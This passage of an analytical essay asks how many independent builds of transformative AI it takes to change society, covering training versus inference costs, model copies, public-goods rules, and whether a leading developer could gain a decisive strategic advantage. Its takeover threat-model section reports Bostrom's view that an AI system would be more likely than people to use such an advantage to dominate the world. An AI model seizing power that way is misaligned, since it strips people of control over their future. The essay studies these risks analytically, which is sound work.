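# How many times transformative AI must be built before it changes society

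## What counts as building it and what counts as changing society

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Forecasters usually attach a single year to it, and many also picture a single builder. *AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls that picture misleading even if progress is rapid, and says it is common to many models of how people will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can). The dispute affects when to expect the change, because society might change once one developer has a capable enough system, or only after several others have built it too.

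"The year transformative AI arrives" can refer to any of four events:

- the first build, when one developer finishes training a capable enough system, perhaps without telling anyone;
- the second build, when another developer reaches the same capability;
- wide access, when most people and firms could use such a system if they chose to;
- wide use, when enough of them do use it to change how the economy and the state work.

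These events may be years apart, and their order can vary. If a developer sells access the day training ends, wide access comes before the second build. If the developer keeps the system in-house, a rival may build its own before the public can use either one.

A researcher who hopes to test the system before anyone runs it at scale needs to know the date of the first build. An official in charge of chip exports is more concerned with the second build, and a labour ministry with wide use. Funders also plan around these dates. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a forecast of transformative AI for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that a plausible case for arrival within 10 to 20 years justified grants aimed at particular institutions and machine-learning methods. A plausible range of 40 to 80 years would have favoured slower work, such as programmes for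 high school students. If 20 years separate the first build from wide use, one forecast can support either set of grants, depending on which event the reader has in mind.

### Paying once to train and every time to use

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, explains that during training the network processes a very large body of examples, and when it makes mistakes an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Nobody writes the rules by hand, and the developer ends up with a file of weights. Copying that file is enough to copy the model.

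Running the finished model is called inference. Training and inference both use computation, or "compute". A developer pays for training compute once per model, while inference compute costs money every time someone uses the model. The resources needed to develop a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Some invented figures show why the difference matters. Suppose training costs $500 million, each task costs ten cents to run, and the world wants 100 billion tasks a year. One developer serving all of that demand spends $500 million once and $10 billion every year. Five developers who each train their own model and split the demand spend $2.5 billion once, and the yearly bill is still $10 billion. In general, k developers spend kT on training and cN on use, where T is the cost of one training effort, c the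 cost of a task and N the number of tasks. Extra builds raise only the first term. (Competition among the five might well lower the price that users pay, and so raise N, but that is an effect of rivalry and not of any gain in capability.)

The split is less clean than it was. The same experts note that since January 2025, capability gains have come increasingly from techniques applied after initial training and from extra compute at the time of use. The same weights are therefore more useful to the owner of a data centre than to the owner of one server, who can have them and still lack much of the capability.

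### How large a change

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave two definitions of transformative AI on behalf of Open Philanthropy. The rough definition is AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The detailed definition lists several descriptions, and AI that meets any one of them counts as transformative. The simplest description is AI that can perform, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.

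The two definitions describe different events. The rough one requires a transition, which depends on wide use, while the detailed one is met as soon as a system that can do most jobs is built, even if it is never deployed. Karnofsky accepted that neither definition strictly implies the other, then used the detailed one to forecast at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. That forecast was mostly about what AI systems would be able to do, but a reader who knew only the rough definition would think it was about society.

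Three years later Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, reported that most people who encountered the rough definition misunderstood it. Cotra gave Filan a numerical measure, growth ten times faster than today's. The economy now doubles about every 25 years, growing 2.8% a year. Under Cotra's measure it would double every 2.5 years, growing about 32% a year. Over 25 years, output would double ten times instead of once, reaching 1,024 times its starting level.

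Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on growth, but according to Epoch AI, a research group that published a visual guide to the forecast, she set out to predict the year in which one project could afford the compute to train a "transformative model", a single model that would have this effect if many copies of it ran. A project can afford a training run before carrying it out, so the date falls, if anything, before the first build. Cotra treated the date as a proxy that could be too late or too early. Several specialised models might together transform the economy sooner, or a shortage of data might delay developers after the compute had become affordable.

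Much weaker thresholds have nearly the same name. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) proposed three levels, all requiring change that is "practically irreversible", meaning that no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. "Narrowly transformative" AI could bring such change to one domain, as nuclear weapons did to warfare. Permanently reorganising a single profession, such as translation or radiology, would also qualify. "Transformative AI" could change most important aspects of life, as electricity did, and would show up as a general rise in productivity. Only "radically transformative AI" matches the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Karnofsky and Cotra reserve the term "transformative AI" for this top level, so two people who disagree about the date of transformative AI may have different levels in mind.

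The number of builds needed also depends on the threshold chosen. One government with one surveillance model could irreversibly change policing on its own territory, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that wider use of the AI of their day might already be enough for that. For an economy to double every 2.5 years, the capability must be at work in most of its sectors, or in one firm as large as an economy. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found no clear evidence that any one technology had ever caused change on that scale alone; clusters of technologies seem to have done it together. They said AI might be an exception, since it is a method that produces many technologies.

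### Who counts as having built it

Independent development means that a developer reaches a capability through its own training, without using another developer's weights or model outputs. Reproduction is broader and means that a later developer reaches a capability another already has, by any route, including learning from the first. A holder is anyone who possesses a model's weights and can run it without the developer's permission. A customer who rents access over the internet is not a holder, because the developer can cut off that access.

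Five cases show where the lines fall.

| Case | What the newcomer takes from another developer | Adds an independent developer? | Adds a holder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab works alone | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| A lab follows published methods | Ideas | Yes | Yes |
| A lab distils a rival's model | The rival's outputs | No | Yes |
| A firm fine-tunes an open-weight model | The weights | No | Yes |
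| A thief copies the file | The weights | No | Yes |

A lab that follows published methods should still count as building transformative AI, because it could train a successor even if the first developer shut down tomorrow. The published methods save it many failed experiments, but it still has to find the chips, data and staff, and pay for the training.

A lab that relies on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, would lose access to the stronger model. Such a lab has reproduced the capability, has its own weights and has learned something about training, so it may become an independent developer later, but for now it is only a new holder. The boundary is blurry in practice because the web contains a lot of model-written text, so a lab that trains on web data learns a little from its rivals even if it doesn't intend to. It seems sensible to call this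 distillation only when a developer deliberately collects a rival's outputs.

Open weights are weights that a developer has published for anyone to download, run and modify. Fine-tuning is further training, usually brief, that adapts an existing model to a particular job. It produces new weights, and the *Glossary* from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, lists fine-tuned weights as a type of model weights. But a firm that fine-tunes an open model starts with a capability that someone else paid to develop, as does someone who steals the weights. Theft differs from fine-tuning in law and usually in intent, but both add a holder of the capability without adding a developer.

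The number of holders can therefore grow much faster than the number of developers. A handful of developers may work at the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time, while a single open release creates thousands of holders in a week. How soon that release comes depends on the lag between one model reaching a level of capability and a later model matching it. Researchers can measure this lag. The number of holders is also hard to reduce, since nobody can recall weights once they are public.

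### Best-shot, summed and weakest-link effects

Whether a second developer or a thousandth holder makes any difference depends on how the separate efforts combine. Economists have studied this problem for public goods. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) defines a public good as one that is available to everyone and that one person can use without leaving less for others. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three rules by which individual contributions might combine into the amount everyone gets.

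Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the rules with a city under attack. If the strength of the city's one wall depends on all its builders' work, their contributions are summed. If attackers will come over the wall at its lowest point, only the smallest contribution counts, which is the weakest-link rule. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, the best-shot rule applies. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to the original article, writes X for the amount available to the community and xᵢ for person i's contribution. The summed rule is then X = Σxᵢ, the weakest-link rule is X = min xᵢ, and the best-shot rule is X = max xᵢ.

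*Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) identifies whether an outcome depends mainly on one actor or needs something from many as an important issue for AI. Suppose three contributors score 9, 6 and 2. The best shot is 9, the sum is 17 and the weakest link is 2. If a fourth contributor joins with a score of 1, the best shot stays at 9, the sum rises to 18 and the weakest link falls to 1.

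A best-shot effect in AI is one that the most capable developer sets for everyone, so a single build is enough to produce it. A vaccine design is a benign example, since the world needs only one that works. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), an economic model of competing AI firms, contains a harmful example, in which the chance of disaster depends on how far the leading firm's capability has run ahead of a steadily rising level of safety. A firm in second place doesn't directly add to that chance, though the leader may go faster to stay ahead of it.

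Economic growth is closer to a summed effect because it depends on total use across society. Total use depends on adoption (one person's or organisation's decision to use a technology) and diffusion (the spread of such use through society). The effect on growth therefore doesn't depend on any particular number of developers. One supplier with enough chips could in principle serve every adopter, while even fifty suppliers would change little if customers were reluctant.

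Weakest-link effects depend on the least careful holder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. If nine of ten holders of such a model keep the safeguards on, the tenth can still do the damage. The first build may therefore do no harm, and the damage might come from any later holder.

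Under the weakest-link rule in Varian's model, adding holders lowers reliability when they differ in how burdensome they find effort, but changes nothing when they are identical. Each agent increases effort until the burden of a little more equals the benefit, and the agent who finds effort most burdensome sets the level for everybody. A larger group drawn from a mixed population will tend to include someone who finds it more burdensome still, so reliability falls as the group grows.

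People can also protect themselves against the failure of the weakest link. In Hirshleifer's best-known example, each inhabitant of the island of Anarchia builds a stretch of sea dyke, and the lowest stretch determines whether the whole island floods. Brooks points out in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that an islander can, at extra cost, build a dyke around all of their own land and stay dry whatever the neighbours do. A hospital can similarly protect itself by hardening its computers against AI-assisted hacking. It is much harder to protect oneself alone against an engineered pandemic, so the weakest-link rule probably fits biological misuse better than it fits cybercrime.

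These distinctions lead to four views of how many builds it takes. The first is that one build is enough, because software is easy to copy and copies of a single model can do all the work. The second is that the first developer will use its system to pull ahead of everyone else, perhaps gaining what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. The third is that the number of developers hardly matters, because society changes only as fast as people and organisations adopt the technology. The fourth is that the number of holders matters, because some of the largest effects, especially the harmful ones, may not occur until the capability reaches someone willing to misuse it.

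## The view that one build is enough because software can be copied

Once a developer has trained a model, a second copy costs almost nothing to make. On the simplest view of transformative AI, that settles the matter. One developer trains a capable enough model and runs millions of copies, and the copies transform the economy whether or not anyone else ever trains another. The argument needs four premises:

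1. One model can do enough kinds of work to transform the economy.
2. A copy costs little compared with training the model.
3. Enough chips exist to run as many copies as the work requires.
4. The owner lets people use the copies.

If all four are true, a later build might still affect prices or safety, but society could change without it. Customers might adopt the technology slowly, but a second developer wouldn't obviously make them adopt it faster.

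### One model for most kinds of work

*Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, a draft report that Cotra released in 2020, states this view most clearly. Its estimates are now out of date, but its central idea, a single "transformative model" run in many copies, is still in use. Cotra told Filan that a "virtual human", able to do whatever a person can do remotely at about the same speed and cost, would be sufficient, but that a transformative model could be somewhat less capable overall, better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

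Cotra estimated the training compute for such a model by comparing it with the human brain in six ways, which Epoch AI's guide describes. Her lowest estimate, about 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, starts from the computation that one brain performs between birth and the age of 32. The highest, about 10⁴¹, starts from all the computation in animals' nervous systems since neurons first evolved. The three middle estimates, from about 10³² to 10³⁷, assume a network with roughly the brain's processing power, and Cotra gave them 65% of the weight. She then projected how fast algorithms would improve, how fast computation would get cheaper and how much a project would spend, up to a limit of 1% of the largest country's GDP. Combining these projections with the compute estimates, she calculated a chance of about 8% that transformative AI would arrive before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

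The forecast concerns only when one project could afford one training run, so nothing in it depends on a second project.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defended the forecast but doubted that transformative AI would come from a single "master run" in which one AI learned the hardest and broadest tasks by trial and error. He expected narrow systems to prove useful at a few tasks first. Businesses would adopt them, which would bring in money and training data, and the systems would gradually become broader. Eventually some combination of AIs would automate enough of science and technology to be transformative. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he suggested that people might combine many systems with different abilities to do something as difficult as automating science.

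If Karnofsky is right, one training run is not enough, but one developer might be, because a single company could carry out all the runs and combine the results. His account counts against a sole developer only if the systems depend on data or expertise that different firms hold and won't share, such as hospital records or a chip maker's design files. The leading developers sell general-purpose models, as Cotra imagined, but they replace them every few months, so it is hard to single out one run as the build that matters.

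A model that works through a computer also can't do physical work such as bricklaying. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* estimates what would happen if AI did all the work that people can do remotely. The economy would double in size in the most conservative scenario and grow more than tenfold in an optimistic one, which the article rates as more likely. Whether either result is transformative depends on its speed. Cotra's measure requires the economy to double every 2.5 years, and a tenfold increase could sustain that pace for about eight years. The conservative doubling, if spread over 25 years on top of ordinary growth, would raise the growth rate only from 2.8% to about 5.7%.

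Physical work requires robots, which have to be manufactured. Denain and Rivière point out in *How fast could robot production scale up?* that even if robots' abilities improved overnight, production would take time to catch up, because robots need components and factories. This weakens the case that one build is enough less than it first seems to, because a second developer with equally good robot software would face the same wait for factories.

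### Why a second copy needs no second build

Economists call a good nonrival if one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else. Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) made this property central to the theory of economic growth. Romer contrasted a design for a new product, which anyone can copy for a trivial sum, with the ability to add, which costs as much to teach to a second person as to the first. Model weights contain a skill, but they can be copied like a design.

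Romer's main example is a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then makes 100,000 drives a year in one factory. To double its output, the firm builds another factory and hires more workers, but reuses the same design. If it had also doubled the engineering time and designed a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would produce three times as much storage as the original one. Doubling every input more than doubles the output, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

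Jones (2019) concludes in *Paul Romer* that each idea has to be invented only once, and that it is then technologically feasible for any number of people to use it. He adds that patents may restrict its use, and that people can forget an idea and have to reinvent it, as they did with Roman concrete.

However, only the weights are nonrival. A chip that is busy with one customer's request has less capacity for another's, so a model in use is like Romer's drive, which needs factories even though anyone can copy its design. But running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the model. According to Erdil and Besiroglu of Epoch AI, developers commonly train a frontier model on tens of thousands of specialised chips, while each running instance needs only a few dozen. In March 2025, they turned this difference into a formula.

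### What a fixed stock of chips produces

Let T be the compute that a developer spends on training, I the compute it spends on running the model, and f(T, I) the resulting output, such as lines of code of a certain quality. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that, for a given model, twice as many copies do twice as much work. Then f(T, I) = g(T) × I, where g(T) is the output per unit of I.

They also assume that a developer can trade one kind of compute for the other. It might train with less compute and let the model reason for longer on each task, or have the model make many attempts and keep the best. Suppose that output stays the same when the developer divides training compute by x and multiplies inference compute by xᶜ:

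f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × xᶜ)

The number c determines how much more inference compute a model needs to make up for less training. A model with a tenth of the training needs ten times the inference compute to do the same work if c is 1, and about three times if c is 0.5.

This equation holds for every value of x, so we can set x equal to T. Training compute then becomes 1, and the equation becomes f(T, I) = f(1, I × Tᶜ). Since output is proportional to inference compute, the right-hand side equals g(1) × I × Tᶜ. g(1) is a constant, so output is proportional to I × Tᶜ. A developer that doubles both kinds of compute multiplies its output by 2¹⁺ᶜ, or by four if c is 1. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests values of c around 1, but with substantial uncertainty.

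Erdil and Besiroglu did not apply the formula to competing developers, so the following is only an illustration. Suppose one developer has a fixed stock of compute, uses T of it for training and I for inference, and produces output Y. If the same stock is divided evenly among k developers that each train their own model, each has T/k for training and I/k for inference, and produces Y/k¹⁺ᶜ. Together they produce k times that amount, which is Y/kᶜ.

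With c = 1 and ten developers, total output is a tenth of what the sole developer would have produced with the same chips. Each of the ten trains with a tenth of the compute, so its model needs ten times as much inference compute per task. It also has only a tenth of the inference compute. It therefore does a hundredth of the sole developer's work, and ten such developers do a tenth. The result is sensitive to c:

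| Number of developers | Total output if c = 0.5 | Total output if c = 1 | Total output if c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 71% | 50% | 35% |
| 5 | 45% | 20% | 9% |
| 10 | 32% | 10% | 3% |

One objection is that developers can't trade training for inference indefinitely. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that the trade-off typically spans only a few orders of magnitude, but they show that increasing returns only require it to hold within a certain range of ratios of T to I. An even split among ten developers leaves that ratio unchanged, so the limit on the trade-off would not prevent the loss.

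For any given task, there is probably some amount of training beyond which more brings no meaningful improvement. If all ten developers are past that point, splitting the chips among them does no harm. For example, ten adequate translation models can translate as much as one excellent model. Splitting the chips would do the most harm in work such as scientific research, where extra training is likely to keep helping for longest.

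Each of the ten developers could also train a full-sized model. If each training effort took 1% of the compute stock, ten would leave 90% for inference instead of 99%, a loss of only about 9%. But real developers use much more than 1% of their compute to build models. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, estimates that OpenAI used about 44% of its compute for inference and the rest for training and experiments. A stock that supported one effort on that scale could not support ten.

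The most questionable assumption is that the stock of chips is fixed. Rival developers raise money and order chips that a monopolist might not. With c = 1, ten developers would match the sole developer's output if competition made the total stock about 3.2 times as large, since 3.2 squared is roughly ten. Epoch AI estimates that global AI compute tripled in 2025, although nobody knows how much of that growth came from rivalry. The formula gives good reason to think that one build uses chips efficiently, but much less reason to think that a world with one builder would have as many chips as a world with several.

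### How many copies the chips allow

A common argument for abundant copies is that the hardware used to train a model can then run many copies of it. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, suggests that a developer could use its training resources to run millions of instances, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. *Counting AGIs*, a LessWrong post that quotes this passage, also quotes an earlier estimate of 300,000 copies of GPT-4 running in parallel. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* calls the assumption that the copies will run on the training cluster "irregular". A developer still trying to improve its model would presumably want that cluster for more training.

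A safer estimate starts from the chips that a developer uses for inference, as Epoch AI's did for OpenAI. GPT-5, then the company's leading model, produced roughly 19 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of a word). A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours goes through about 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5's output would equal that of 80 million people. But the model often uses far more tokens than a person would need. On software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, GPT-5 used 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do eight hours of human work, so by that measure it matched only 2.4 to 24 million people.

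Epoch AI combined the two methods and got a median estimate of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that the model could already do. Epoch AI thought that 7 million workers, a tiny fraction of the world's workforce, would be too few to drive explosive growth even if they could do everything a person can.

A year later, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) gave much larger numbers. It used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, to estimate that the hardware produced from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on the most capable current models. Working day and night, these agents would put in as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could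 match the hours of 8 billion full-time employees.

Those figures are for the whole industry. OpenAI had about 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A developer that ran frontier agents on 15% of Li and Bye's hardware would match the working hours of 21 to 105 million full-time employees. The top of that range is about the size of the US knowledge workforce, which is around 100 million people.

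One developer's share could also grow. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year through 2025, while the world total tripled in that last year. If two leading companies together started with a fifth of the total and those growth rates continued, they would hold about 80% within five years. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast progress, projects that by the end of 2027 the leading company will use only 6% of its compute to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, equivalent to 50 million people thinking at normal speed. The premise that one developer has enough chips was probably false in 2025, but it could become true within a few years, especially if models that need less compute are good enough for most of the work.

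All these counts depend heavily on how much text each copy has to process at once. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many tokens a second Nvidia's newest chips, which make up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could generate with a large open-weight model. If each request contained 8,000 tokens, they could generate 20 billion. If each contained 128,000, which is closer to what a long programming job requires, they could generate only 500 million, a fortieth as many.

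Demand may also outgrow supply. The same article estimated that the capacity to run models was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand around tenfold. Li later found, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, that the capacity to run agents had grown faster than that, but still less than half as fast as demand. Epoch AI expects that if the gap persists, frontier access will become more expensive and everyday users will move to smaller models.

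A second build would do little to ease this shortage, because all developers compete for chips that need the same scarce parts. According to Epoch AI, four chip designers used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025, and over 90% of the advanced packaging that joins it to processors. Another developer would help only if its orders led manufacturers to expand production.

### The same mistakes everywhere

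Copies of a model share its faults. Suppose a bank's model wrongly approves one fraudulent payment in a thousand. If the bank has a second copy check the first, the second will tend to miss the same payments. If it instead checks with a rival's model that has the same error rate but unrelated errors, only about one in a million will get past both. Copying also helps criminals, because a trick that fools the model at one bank will probably work at every other bank that uses it.

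Copying also lets the developer update every copy within a day of fixing the fault, which no employer can do with a million human clerks. And a second build may be less independent than it looks, since developers train on much of the same web text and use similar methods. If the two banking models share half their errors, adding the second only reduces the proportion of frauds that get through from one in 1,000 to about one in 2,000.

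Hospitals and banks would still have good reason to want two or three independently developed models before handing over critical decisions. But most businesses would probably accept a shared model for ordinary work, since they already rely on a few operating systems and are exposed to the same faults. Shared faults would make a world with one build more fragile and might delay some uses, but that doesn't show that society would stay much as it is.

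### The owner's choice

A good can be nonrival and still excludable, meaning that its owner can keep others from using it. Romer gives the example of computer code, which its owner can protect with copyright or encryption. He also showed that private innovators need some power to set prices, because a firm that sold each unit for only what that unit cost to make would never recover the cost of the design. A sole developer of transformative AI would have a great deal of that power.

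An hour of debugging costs $50 to $100 if a software engineer does it and $1 to $10 if GPT-5 does, according to Epoch AI. If the engineer charges $75, the model costs $5 to run and only one company sells it, that company could charge $70. Employers would still save by switching, so the model would replace a lot of human work. But debugging would cost nearly as much as before, so people would buy little more of it. Competition from a second or third developer could push the price towards $5 and multiply the amount of debugging that customers buy. The extra builds would then change society a good deal, even though they added no new capability.

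A sole supplier might not charge everyone $70. It might sell a weaker version cheaply to customers who would never pay that much, or a government might limit its prices. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, but several developers were competing for customers during that time, so the decline is a poor guide to what a sole supplier would charge.

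The owner might also decide that the copies are worth more to it than to anyone else. When Epoch AI made its estimate for OpenAI, frontier labs employed around 10,000 people in total. If OpenAI had assigned a tenth of its 7 million digital workers to AI research, they would have outnumbered those employees by seventy to one, though they could have done only the tasks that GPT-5 could do. An owner that did the same with a far more capable model might speed up its own research while selling the public very little access to the model.

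## The view that the first developer can pull ahead of everyone else

A developer that reserves its best model for its own research gets help building the next one. If each model speeds up work on its successor, rivals may fall further behind, and a second build may come too late to affect anything. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known version of this argument. He asked whether a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage and so dictate the future.

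A project with this advantage could choose not to use it. Katja Grace (2014) writes in *Superintelligence 7*, a guide to the relevant chapter for an online reading group, that Bostrom thought an AI system would be more likely to use it than a group of people would. Even a leader that held back could decide whether to let anyone else finish building a second system.

### The gap between projects and the length of the takeoff

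Bostrom's "takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Whether the leading project ends up dominant depends on how long takeoff lasts compared with the project's head start over its rival. If the leader is six months ahead and takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes before its rival has started. If takeoff lasts 20 years, the two go through almost all of it at the same time, and the leader is never much stronger.

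When the two lengths are similar, the leader may still win easily, because progress accelerates during takeoff. Suppose, for example, that takeoff lasts a year and that a project's capability t months after its takeoff begins is 12/(12 − t). This formula is invented, and it goes to infinity at month 12, which no real system's capability would. A rival follows the same path one month later.

| Months since the leader's takeoff began | Leader's capability | Rival's capability | Leader's multiple |
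|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 11 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 11.9 | 120 | 10.9 | 11 |

The rival is one month behind throughout, but what it lacks by the end is most of the leader's capability.

To judge how large the gap might be, Bostrom compared past technology races, mainly for bombs and spacecraft. In Grace's summary, the leaders were typically a few months to a few years ahead. The dates of four such races are well known:

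| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 3 weeks |

The length of two of these gaps depends on what counts as catching up. The Soviet device of 1953 got only part of its power from fusion, and the Soviet Union did not test a design comparable to the American one until late 1955. The first American in space made only a suborbital flight, and no American reached orbit until February 1962, ten months after Yuri Gagarin.

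The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and did not take over the world. Readers in Grace's group disagreed about whether it could have. One suggested that it might have attacked Soviet cities with its first few bombs and kept making more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

The atomic bomb is an imperfect precedent for AI. Each bomb needed its own plutonium or enriched uranium, so the first build left the United States with only a handful of weapons, whereas an AI developer can run as many copies of a finished model as its chips allow. A model that can do research might also help design the next model, while having a bomb did not help anyone design the next bomb. This is the main reason to think that a lead in AI could grow, even though the lead in bombs did not.

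### A leader that makes a tenth of the discoveries

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2019) offers a simple model in which one project can overtake the rest of the world without innovating faster than everyone else combined, which sceptics often say it would have to do. In the model, each project discovers ideas at its own rate and either publishes or hoards them. Each can use its own hoarded ideas and everything public.

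Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, gave no figures, but an example with small numbers illustrates his point. Suppose that the leader discovers ten ideas a month, the runner-up eight, and everyone else together 82. The top two projects keep all their ideas secret, the others publish all of theirs, and no two projects discover the same idea.

| | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
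| Public ideas | 984 | 1,968 |
| Ideas the leader can use | 1,104 | 2,208 |
| Ideas the runner-up can use | 1,080 | 2,160 |
| Gap | 24 | 48 |

The leader makes only a tenth of all discoveries, but it can use more ideas than any other project, and its margin over the runner-up doubles in the second year. Kokotajlo expected the real gap to grow faster, because a project with more ideas should find new ones more quickly.

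But the leader in this example is only about 2% ahead after one year, and the same after two. The runner-up gains 90 ideas a month, including public ones, so after the first year it is just eight days behind the leader. The model explains how one project could stay ahead without outproducing the world, but a further argument is needed to show that this lead could be decisive.

### From thirty years to a few months

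Kokotajlo concluded from military history that, on several occasions in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the entire world as it had been 30 years before. His example was Germany in 1939, transported to 1910. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived, and aircraft improved so quickly that planes built 30 years apart could hardly fight each other on equal terms. No country has ever been 30 years ahead of all the others, so the claim is untested.

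He then used a forecast from Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expected AI to bring change like that of the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. If a 30-year lead was enough at the old pace, a three-year lead would be enough at 10 times the speed, and 0.3 years, or less than four months, would be enough at 100 times.

The same formula gives how much faster technology must advance for a given lead to be decisive. The average gap between the best American and Chinese models is roughly seven months. For a seven-month lead to be as decisive as a thirty-year lead in the Industrial Revolution, technology would have to advance about 51 times as fast as it did then (360 months divided by 7).

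Kokotajlo, who said he was no historian, presented the figure of 30 years as a guess. The German army of 1939 would have struggled to find enough fuel in the Europe of 1910. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, also argues that defeating an opponent's forces is easier than governing its people. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but did not get the political outcomes it wanted. On North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, a small group with stone-age tools has repeatedly driven off outsiders. Outsiders could easily destroy the Sentinelese, but could not impose their values on them without doing things the outsiders themselves would find morally unacceptable.

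If world domination means the power to govern, the lead required might be much more than 30 years. Turning a seven-month lead into a 60-year one would require a speed-up of about 103 times. The leader might instead gain a lesser advantage, such as the ability to win a major war with terrible losses. A rival state that feared something worse might also attack before the leader was ready. The race would then have changed society before anyone finished building the AI they were racing to build.

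### Kokotajlo's correction

Kokotajlo at first thought there was at least a 30% chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, even if AI progress was gradual and many projects took part. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he withdrew the argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, though he still believed the conversion from 30 years to a few months.

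Suppose a leader has 300 more ideas than its rival, and the rival gains 100 a year. The leader is three years ahead. If the rival's pace rises to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas put the leader less than four months ahead. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 more ideas than its rival.

Whether the first developer can pull ahead depends on where its new ideas come from. Kokotajlo's review compares two projects that keep all their new ideas to themselves to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most new ideas are public, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the second car is soon only a fraction of a second behind.

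We can turn this into a formula that he did not write down. Let f be the share of the leader's new ideas that it discovers itself, the rest being public. Suppose that f stays constant and that each project's own discoveries are proportional to the ideas it can use. The gap in ideas then grows at a steady percentage rate, a, while the overall pace of progress grows at the faster rate a/f. By the time the pace has risen s-fold, the gap has grown by a factor of sᶠ.

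A lead that was worth L years at the old pace is now worth L × sᶠ years at the old pace. On Kokotajlo's assumption, it is decisive once that number reaches 30. The table shows what becomes of a three-year lead:

| Share of its new ideas that the leader discovers itself | Value of the lead after a 10-fold speed-up | Value of the lead after a 100-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 years | 300 years |
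| 50% | 9.5 years | 30 years |
| 30% | 6 years | 12 years |
| 10% | 3.8 years | 4.8 years |

The required speed-up of 51 given earlier for a seven-month lead assumed that the leader got nothing from public research. If half its new ideas come from public research, the required speed-up is about 2,600, well outside Christiano's range. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably still be able to pull ahead. Under the formula, it would not, unless it began with a lead of more than seven years or its share of the research rose during the takeoff.

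The share of its new ideas that the leading developer discovers itself might well rise. That share depends on how much everyone else publishes, as well as on how good the leader is. If every major developer stopped publishing, even a company responsible for a tenth of the world's research would have to discover all its new ideas itself, and so would its rivals. Secrecy across the industry therefore protects a lead more than secrecy at one company does.

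### Size, sales and leaks

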